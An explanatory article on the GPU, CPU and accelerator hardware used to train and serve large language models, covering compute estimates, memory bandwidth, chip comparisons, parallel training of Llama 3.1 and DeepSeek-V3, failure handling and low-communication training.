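# GPUs, CPUs and Virtual GPU Slices: The Hardware Behind Large Language Models and the Rules on Access to It

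## How language models use GPUs and CPUs

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), with ordinary processors (CPUs) working alongside. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but the chips also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Many users rent this hardware from cloud companies by the hour, sometimes as a fraction of a chip. Training the largest models takes a great many GPUs, and governments now treat access to them as a way to control AI. People in the field call what the chips provide "compute", which can mean processing power or the amount of processing done.

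### Parameters and tokens

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, or weights, stored in large tables called matrices. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 70 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. For the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

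The model converts each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by its own tables of parameters. One part of the layer, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

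Training sets the model's parameters, which start out random. The model predicts the next token of a real text, then software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large model, this repeats over trillions of tokens. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces output for users. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody sends a prompt.

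### Why a GPU and not a CPU

Multiplying a list of 8,000 numbers by a table of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns takes 64 million multiplications and about as many additions. None of the 8,000 results depends on the others, so a machine can work on them all at the same time. The job repeats the same small step on different numbers and involves no decisions.

A CPU has at most a few dozen cores, or somewhat more in a large server chip, and each core can run its own program, choose its next instruction based on a result, and switch tasks quickly. The Vera CPU, which NVIDIA sells alongside its newest GPUs, has 88 cores that run 176 threads. Cloud providers rent CPUs by the vCPU, which is usually one thread. A GPU lacks most of this flexibility and uses the silicon for arithmetic instead. Wccftech, a hardware news site, counts over 20,000 cores in Blackwell Ultra, the NVIDIA design inside the B300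 chip. Comparing core counts overstates the GPU's advantage, because a GPU "core" is little more than a single arithmetic unit.

Those units work in groups, and a group is efficient only while all its units carry out the same instruction. If a program sends half of the group down one branch and half down another, the group runs the branches in turn while part of it sits idle. This makes a GPU poorly suited to running an operating system or a web browser. It hardly affects matrix multiplication, which has no branches.

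Tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single operation, do most of the computation in current GPUs. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) summarizes a modern GPU as "a bunch of compute cores" for matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has the same basic design but was not developed from graphics chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that the TPU reads data once, then passes it through a grid of thousands of arithmetic units, each adding to a running result, without going back to memory in between. "Accelerator" is the general word for any chip of this type.

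### Counting the operations

The amount of computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s in this field. The NVIDIA H100, for years the standard AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

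Kaplan and colleagues introduced a rule that estimates the number of operations a training run needs using only N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens.

Start with the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. For each token, every parameter multiplies one number, and the product goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so 2N per token. Then comes the backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers. For every table of parameters the software has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters (so that it can adjust them) and how the error depends on the numbers that came into the table (so that it can carry the correction back to the layer before). Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward multiplication, which makes 4N per token. Adding up and multiplying by the number of tokens gives

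C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, Patel and Singh get 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need some 200 years for that.

The formula is an approximation, and studies differ on which parameters they include in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which is substantial for small models. A model with 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers has about 85 million parameters in its layers and, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, another 39 million in the vocabulary table. In a model with 80 layers and lists of 8,000 numbers, the same vocabulary adds less than one percent to the parameter count.

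The formula 6ND underestimates the computation needed for long texts. It leaves out attention's comparisons of each token with the tokens before it, which take more computation as the text gets longer. By the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, this extra computation, as a fraction of 2N, is the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the length of the list of numbers representing each token. With lists of 8,000 numbers and the 1,024-token passages they used, the extra is about one percent. With passages of 131,072 tokens it is 137 percent, so the true count is more than double what the formula gives.

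A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to Patel and Singh, Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 12.9 billion, but the memory required depends on all 46.7 billion, because every expert has to be ready in case a token needs it.

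### Number formats

Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes and can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit number takes up one byte and can represent 256, and a 4-bit number can represent only 16. Llama 3 70B therefore occupies 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits also need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the peak speed.

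Storing numbers with only 256 possible values introduces rounding error, and the problem is worse in large models. To fit a group of numbers into those values, software scales them all by the same factor, chosen so that the largest fits. Patel and Singh report that in models beyond roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the intermediate results are often around a hundred times larger than the rest. If those set the scale, nearly everything else rounds to a handful of values, and the quality of the output drops sharply. Engineers have several ways to avoid this, such as keeping the outsized numbers in a wider format. The H100 handles part of the problem in the chip. According to NVIDIA, its "transformer engine" chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in each layer. Stored parameters are easier to compress than intermediate results. One popular method reduces them to three or four bits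 each, with minimal loss of accuracy according to Patel and Singh.

So a chip has no single peak speed, and a figure without its number format means little. Advertised speeds can also rely on an assumption that most models do not meet. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure given earlier, but a footnote marks this speed as "with sparsity". It assumes that two out of every four parameters are zero, so the chip can skip them. Engineers call speeds without this assumption "dense". The H100's dense speed on 8-bit numbers is also 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so the two figures are easy to confuse. All speeds in the comparison below are dense.

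Even dense peaks are a little optimistic. In the *All About Rooflines* section of *How To Scale Your Model*, Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) write that an H100 usually achieves 80 to 85 percent of its claimed peak speed, compared with close to 95 percent for TPUs. Google designs the TPU, so readers may want to treat the comparison with caution, but the H100 figure is still useful.

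### Memory and the roofline

While an accelerator runs a model, it keeps the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), which is how fast data can move from the memory to the arithmetic units. The 16-bit version of Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, so it does not fit on one H100.

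Bandwidth is the less obvious limit. A chip can multiply only the numbers that have reached it. Each job requires time for arithmetic and time for delivering data. The chip can do both at once, so the job takes as long as the slower of the two. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson turned this into a simple diagram, the roofline model, in 2008. The cloud company Modal recounts the model's history in its glossary.

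The model needs two ratios, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines neatly. The arithmetic intensity of a job is the number of operations it performs for each byte it loads from memory. The machine balance of a chip is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, also in FLOP per byte. In symbols, with P for peak speed, W for memory bandwidth and I for intensity:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and W × I

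On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a line that slopes upward and then goes flat. Jobs on the slope are memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits them, while jobs under the flat part are compute-bound, or limited by arithmetic speed. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, the corner lies at 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte.

When a chip runs b tokens together through a table of a language model's parameters with m rows and n columns, it does 2 × b × m × n operations. The table takes up 2 × m × n bytes at 16 bits per parameter. The lists of numbers going in and coming out are tiny by comparison as long as b is small. Dividing operations by bytes gives an intensity of about b, the number of tokens that share one reading of the table.

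In training, all the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 passages of 4,096 tokens on 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. With that many tokens, the incoming and outgoing lists are no longer tiny and add to the bytes moved. Even so, a table of 8,000 by 8,000 gives an intensity of roughly 3,200 FLOP per byte, more than ten times what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

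When a model answers one user, it must finish each token before it can begin the next, so b equals one. The parameters of Llama 3 8B take up 16 GB. An H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read them and about 0.016 milliseconds to do the 16 billion operations that one token requires, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the chip served 300 users with each reading of the parameters, it would produce nearly 300 times as much text in little more time, at least until other demands on memory slowed it down.

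Arithmetic speed overstates the GPU's advantage in generating text for a single user, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of that work. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* gives the example of a CPU that performs 1 teraFLOP/s and has a memory bandwidth of 50 GB/s. The H100 does arithmetic nearly a thousand times as fast but reads memory only 67 times as fast. The CPU could generate about three tokens per second with Llama 3 8B. This is slow but still useful, which is why people can run small models on a laptop, although they could not train a model of substantial size on one.

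Memory limits LLM hardware more than arithmetic does during text generation, but not during the main phase of training. Patel and Singh call memory the decisive constraint on LLM hardware in general, and energy use supports them on text generation. In the older chip measurements they cite, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the chip takes only a few. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a work on shrinking models, describes the main phase of training as firmly compute-bound, meaning that the speed of arithmetic limits it.

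Number formats also affect whether computation or memory bandwidth limits a job. Storing the parameters at 8 bits while still calculating at 16 halves the bytes the chip has to read, so it becomes compute-bound with half as many tokens. In the worked problems of How To Scale Your Model, this lowers the threshold on an earlier Google TPU from 240 tokens to 120. Switching the arithmetic to 8 bits too raises the threshold back to about 243, because the chip then calculates twice as fast.

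### Current chips compared

The table compares the H100 with two later NVIDIA generations and Ironwood, the newest TPU that Google offers for general use. The B300 figures come from NVIDIA and from *NVIDIA B300*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's speed for an eight-chip board works out to the same speed per chip as SemiAnalysis gives. The Rubin figures also come from NVIDIA. Google Cloud gives a speed of 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 petaFLOP/s each. Ironwood's memory figures are calculated from the comparison with its successor in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

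| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s, dense) | HBM size (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Machine balance at 8 bits (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.98 | 80 | 3.35 | 591 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4.5 | 288 (268 usable) | 8.0 | 563 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 | 911 |
| Google Ironwood | 4.6 | about 192 | about 7.4 | about 620 |

Older accounts of Rubin, including the one in Tom's Hardware, give it 22 TB/s of bandwidth; 19.2 is the figure that NVIDIA now publishes.

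The table only partly supports the common view, repeated in *Compression Trinity*, that memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed and that chips therefore need ever higher intensity to stay busy. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold and bandwidth not quite sixfold, so the balance increased. But at 16 bits Rubin reaches 4 petaFLOP/s, only about four times the H100's speed, and the balance fell from 295 to 208. NVIDIA has concentrated its arithmetic gains in narrow formats. At 4 bits, which the H100's tensor cores do not support, the B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s and Rubin 35. Whether memory is falling behind therefore depends on how many bits the job needs. Because the balance differs between chips, the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out.

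Google has begun to design separate chips for work limited by arithmetic speed and work limited by memory bandwidth. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) wrote in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, which announced the chips, that hardware must improve in more than operations per second. The training chip, TPU 8t, has a 4-bit speed of 12.6 petaFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 TB/s, which is lower than Ironwood's. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has a lower 4-bit speed of 10.1 petaFLOP/s, but a higher bandwidth of 8.6 TB/s and a third more memory. Tom's Hardware relays an analysis that attributes the 8t's slower memory to cost and manufacturing yield. That may well be right, but slower memory also does less harm in training than in inference. Google Cloud still lists both chips as "coming soon".

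### Nodes, clusters and H100-equivalents

The basic machine for running large models is the node, a single server that typically holds eight GPUs and one or two CPUs. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, has eight B300 GPUs, Intel Xeon CPUs and 2.1 TB of total GPU memory, and it draws about 14 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of nodes connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. The distinction between a node and a cluster has recently become less clear. NVIDIA sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single computer, and Google's counterpart to a cluster, the pod, contains 9,216 Ironwood chips.

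Chips differ so much that adding up hardware across companies requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses it to estimate who holds how much compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the conversion divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. A B300 or an Ironwood therefore counts as 2.3 H100s, a Rubin as 8.8, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. US export rules use a different measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP).

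The conversion to H100-equivalents does not account for memory. A Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s but has only 3.6 times the memory and 5.7 times the bandwidth of one H100, and the bandwidth ratio is a much better guide to how quickly it can answer a single user. The B300 and its predecessor, the B200, count as the same number of H100s because they have the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 has 49 percent more memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and is 50 percent faster at 4 bits. Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate, citing differences in memory and software stability, and considers them most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to how large a model somebody could train, but a rougher guide to how many people they could serve.

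## Training one model on thousands of GPUs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s and released it in July 2024. Bigger clusters and better models have followed, but their developers publish much less about the hardware. This section uses Meta's run as its main example because the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), remains one of the fuller accounts of a large training run.

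### Why one GPU is not enough

At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB, which already fills the HBM of ten H100s. Training needs several more numbers for every parameter. The backward pass produces a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the correction to that parameter. The optimiser, the routine that applies the corrections, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many corrections are so small that a 16-bit number would round them away. In a common recipe this adds up to

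2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to about 6.5 TB, the combined memory of 81 H100s. In practice, training takes more GPUs because they must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a recipe for measuring how fast a cluster trains this model, requires at least 576 GPUs with 80 GB each.

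Finishing training in weeks rather than years takes even more GPUs. Meta's compute budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching C = 6ND for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. One H100 at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 1,200 years. At the 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Meta achieved on its full cluster, 576 GPUs would need a little over five years and 16,384 GPUs about ten weeks.

### One training step

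In each training step, the cluster processes one batch of text, which was 16 million tokens for most of Llama's training. The simplest way to divide a batch is data parallelism, in which every GPU, or group of GPUs, holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch.

Each copy runs the forward and backward passes on its own text, which gives it a gradient for every parameter. These gradients differ between copies, so the copies exchange gradients over the network until each has the average for the whole batch. The optimiser then adjusts the parameters in the same way on every copy, so the copies are still identical when the next step begins.

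Training on 16 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND estimate. Meta's cluster could do that in a little over six seconds, and its training schedule ran to 1.2 million steps. No copy of the model can start a step until every copy has delivered its gradients from the previous step, so the slowest GPU limits the speed of the whole cluster.

Small models need only data parallelism. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes training models of up to 8 billion parameters on 60 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps, with a full copy on each GPU because the parameters fit comfortably in its 96 GB of memory. The largest model's parameters take up only 16 GB, but its full training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take up 128 GB, too much for one GPU. The usual solution is to divide the optimiser's numbers among the GPUs, so that each GPU updates only its own share of the parameters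 and sends the new values to the rest. Meta used a version of this called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

### Splitting the model

Llama 3.1 405B is too large for one GPU, so Meta split both the model and the training text across GPUs. Each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, and the cluster held 128 copies.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Meta set up 16 stations of eight GPUs, each with about eight of the 126 layers. A station processes some text, passes the resulting lists of numbers to the next station, and takes in more text, as on an assembly line. Stations near the end wait at the start of a step, and those near the beginning wait for the backward pass to return. Splitting the text into small portions, or micro-batches, shortens the wait. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the idle time as a fraction of the working time:

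idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m)

Here p is the number of stations, m the number of micro-batches, and v the number of separate blocks of layers at each station. With 16 stations, 16 micro-batches and one block per station, the GPUs would idle for almost as long as they worked. With four blocks per station, idle time would fall to 23 percent of working time. Larger clusters make it harder to keep the GPUs busy. When Meta doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch the same size, each copy of the model had 16 passages to process per batch instead of 32, and the GPUs' speed fell from 43 to 41 percent of its peak.

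Tensor parallelism also splits individual layers. The eight GPUs in a pipeline stage each hold an eighth of every parameter matrix, so each computes only part of a layer's result. They have to combine these parts before the next layer can begin.

Meta's settings allow a rough estimate of the traffic. In one step, each copy of the model processes about 131,000 tokens, and the list of 16,384 numbers for each token takes 32 KB. Tensor parallelism normally combines partial lists four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A GPU that works on eight layers therefore sends about 240 GB per step. For data parallelism, the same GPU sends about 19 GB of gradients and updated values for its 3.2 billion parameters. Pipeline parallelism sends only finished lists from one stage to the next, a few gigabytes for each block of layers.

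Each GPU had a link of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second between Meta's servers. On that link, the data-parallel traffic would take about 0.4 seconds of the six-second step, and most of it can travel while the GPUs calculate. The tensor-parallel traffic would take nearly five seconds, and the GPUs would spend much of that time waiting because the next multiplication depends on the result. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, where NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, is much faster. In a rack such as the NVL72, NVLink connects 72 GPUs, so a tensor-parallel group can extend across the rack.

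Data parallelism could spread across the building. Meta's network grouped GPUs into pods of 3,072, and all the GPUs in a pod could communicate at full speed at once. Eight pods in one building formed a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, and Llama was trained on 16,384 of them. The links between pods had a seventh of the capacity needed for full-speed communication, and Meta's scheduling software minimized traffic between pods.

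Late in training, Meta switched to passages of 131,072 tokens, whose intermediate results take up far more memory. It split each passage across 16 groups of GPUs, a technique called context parallelism. The same cluster then held eight copies of the model instead of 128 and ran at 38 percent of its peak speed.

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs. In every layer that has experts, each token's list travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its experts were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and communication would have taken about as long as computation.

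DeepSeek dealt with this in two ways. It limited each token to four servers, because the network between servers carried 50 GB/s per GPU, while NVLink within each server carried 160 GB/s. It also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so that a GPU can calculate for one portion while it sends data for another. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks solely for moving data. It did not use tensor parallelism, which it described as costly.

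### Failures and checkpoints

When one GPU fails, a cluster working in lockstep usually stops. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures for the cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once every six years on average, a cluster of 16,384 chips has a failure about every three hours.

To limit the work lost to failures, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state in permanent storage. After a failure, software removes the faulty server, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. With a failure every three hours and a checkpoint every hour, the cluster would lose half an hour per failure on average, or a sixth of its time. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, it would lose under three percent. Frequent checkpoints need fast storage because all the GPUs write at once. Meta's storage could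 sustain writes of 2 TB/s, enough to save the 6.5 TB of Llama's training state in about three seconds.

Over 54 days of Llama's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unplanned. It traced about 78 percent of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Its table attributes 268 to GPU problems, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Those 268 are 64 percent of the unplanned interruptions, but the report's text gives 58.7 percent, apparently because the table lists 148 as 30.1 percent instead of 35. CPUs caused two interruptions, in a cluster with one CPU for every four GPUs. With automatic recovery, staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and the cluster spent over 90 percent of the period on useful training.

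Earlier runs went much worse. Meta trained its OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs of the generation before the H100. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that this run lost 56 percent of its time to failures, with more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. That works out to one interruption per GPU every 11 months. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which comes to the same rate. The rate in the Llama run was one per GPU in nearly six years. The sources may define an interruption differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. ByteDance has since reported 97 percent useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

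A GPU that still works but has become slow can hold up thousands of others without stopping the job, and Meta wrote tools to find such GPUs. Six of the 419 interruptions came from silent data corruption, where a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Because the GPUs run in lockstep, they can all pause at once to save a checkpoint or wait for data, and the data centre's power draw can then change by tens of megawatts in an instant.

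### What two runs cost in hardware

The GPU-hours for Llama come from the model card, the public description released with a model, on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page. The DeepSeek figures cover pre-training, the main phase of next-token prediction. DeepSeek's compute and speed figures and Llama's average speed are calculated here with 6ND.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
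| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | about 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPUs | up to 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.66 million |
| Average speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | 342 | 343 |

Llama's training averaged 342 teraFLOP/s, or 35 percent of the H100's peak, while Meta reports 38 to 43 percent for its settings. Meta measured its figures while training was running, whereas the GPU-hours used to calculate the average presumably include restarts and other lost time.

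The two average speeds are almost the same, even though DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. DeepSeek reached only about 17 percent of that peak, probably because of the communication between experts. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, made this worse because it has slower links between GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the low cost to designing the software around the hardware, and contrasts DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs with rivals' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. Without that design work, the GPUs would probably have been idle much more of the time. But DeepSeek needed only about a twelfth of Llama's GPU-hours, and by this count nearly all of the saving came from using a smaller part of the model for each token.

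DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. DeepSeek noted that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarizes the technical report for Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters that the Korean company Upstage trained on 60 servers of B200s. Some standard software did not yet support these newer chips. At one point, loading the training data took over eight hours because processes blocked one another's access to the files. When the developers went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, presumably per GPU. They had been using FSDP across the whole cluster, and recovered speed by switching to a variant that splits parameters within smaller groups, which sends less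 data over the slow links.

### How rarely developers disclose their hardware

Accounts as detailed as Meta's are unusual. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, checked the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Their software searched each model's card, any linked paper and any code repository for signs of the chips used in training. It found none for more than 40 percent of the models. It found signs of NVIDIA chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

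The true rate of disclosure is probably lower, because the test was lenient. A mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, counted as strong evidence of training on NVIDIA chips, but a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. The search also covered only the maker of the chips, while the comparison of Llama and DeepSeek required knowing how many chips each developer used and for how long.

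Companies that keep their models private disclose no more about their training hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI have used chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but according to Ríos and colleagues, neither discloses which hardware trained which model. In China, Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose documentation showed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek has also used them.

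### Reinforcement learning

Almost all the GPU-hours in the table went into predicting existing text. Developers then train the model further on text it has written itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, software scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from another model or from an automatic check, such as running code the model wrote to see if it works. Writing the answers is inference, so a single reinforcement learning job needs hardware for inference as well as training.

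By the operation counts behind the 6ND estimate, a model with N parameters uses 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If the model trains on every answer it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It can still take most of the time, because memory bandwidth limits its speed.

For Llama 3.1, Meta used rejection sampling, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning in which even most of the arithmetic is inference. The model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, a second model picked the best, and Meta trained on that one. Generating twenty answers takes 40N operations for each token of answer length, and training on the best one takes 6N, so inference makes up about 87 percent of the total. Better memory management for text generation more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling.

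The machines that generate the answers also need the new parameters after each update, or they keep using an outdated model. For a model of Llama's size, that means sending 810 GB to every copy.

After pre-training, DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text that V3 can handle. Post-training, which included reinforcement learning and training on example answers, took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2 percent of the total for training V3. This was in 2024, before long reinforcement-learning runs became a standard way to teach models to reason. The share is probably much higher in current models, but few developers publish it.

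### Training with little communication

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, which rules out clusters in different cities unless very fast links connect them. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from Google DeepMind that makes the exchanges rarer. Each group of chips, called a learner, holds a full copy of the model and trains alone for H steps. The learners then compare how far their parameters have moved:

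Δ = the average, over all learners, of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

A second optimiser treats Δ as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters. Every learner then starts again from these parameters. The optimiser carries over part of its previous update, which gives a much better model than averaging the copies. Total traffic falls by a factor of H.

In basic DiLoCo, the learners still send everything at once, so they briefly need a fast connection. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. Training continues during each exchange, and each learner applies the result a few steps late, with little effect on quality. All learners still have to stay synchronized, so a failure in one delays the others.

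*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that removes that requirement. A central program, which runs only on CPUs, collects fragments from the learners that are ready and waits briefly for slower ones. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, then sends the updated fragment back. If a learner fails, the others continue and it rejoins later.

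The main Decoupled DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight learners. Without failures, the model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.8 percent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent for ordinary data parallelism. Another test simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year. Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88 percent of the cluster's time useful, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training, and the two methods' benchmark averages were within a point of each other. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

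A rate of one failure per chip per year matches the OPT run but is about six times the rate in the Llama run. At Llama's rate, a cluster would need some 870,000 GPUs to fail as often as the smallest cluster in the simulation, which has 150,000 chips. Ordinary training still reached 88 percent on that cluster, so the gain in reliability matters mainly for clusters far larger than Llama's or for less reliable chips. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the gain look larger by comparing 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for ordinary training that cannot continue on fewer chips after a failure. The fairer comparison is with the 58 percent for training that can.

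The bandwidth saving is useful at any size. In Douillard's simulation of training across eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. His team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

Model quality drops if the central program does not wait for learners at all. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's TPU, a small model scored 37.6 percent on image benchmarks when the program waited for all eight learners at every exchange, and 25.7 percent when it went ahead with whichever learner was ready. With a short waiting period, the model scored 37.0 percent and no chips sat idle.

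The 12-billion-parameter model is the largest in Google's published tests of the method. The run on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but they tested no model close to Llama's size. Each learner must also hold the whole model, so for a model that large, every site would still need at least the 81 H100s from the memory calculation, and in practice probably several hundred.

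## Serving a trained model to users

Training Llama 3.1 405B took up to 16,384 GPUs, but a single server with eight H100s can run the finished model if the operator stores its parameters at 8 bits. Serving is difficult because requests arrive at unpredictable times, vary greatly in length, and come from people who don't want to wait. Most of the examples below use Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model from the same family, at 8 bits per parameter on one H100.

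### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A server handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before.

Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and the answer 500. At two operations per parameter per token, prefill takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 140 milliseconds at the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The chip reads the 70 GB of parameters only once during prefill, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s, so arithmetic limits prefill speed.

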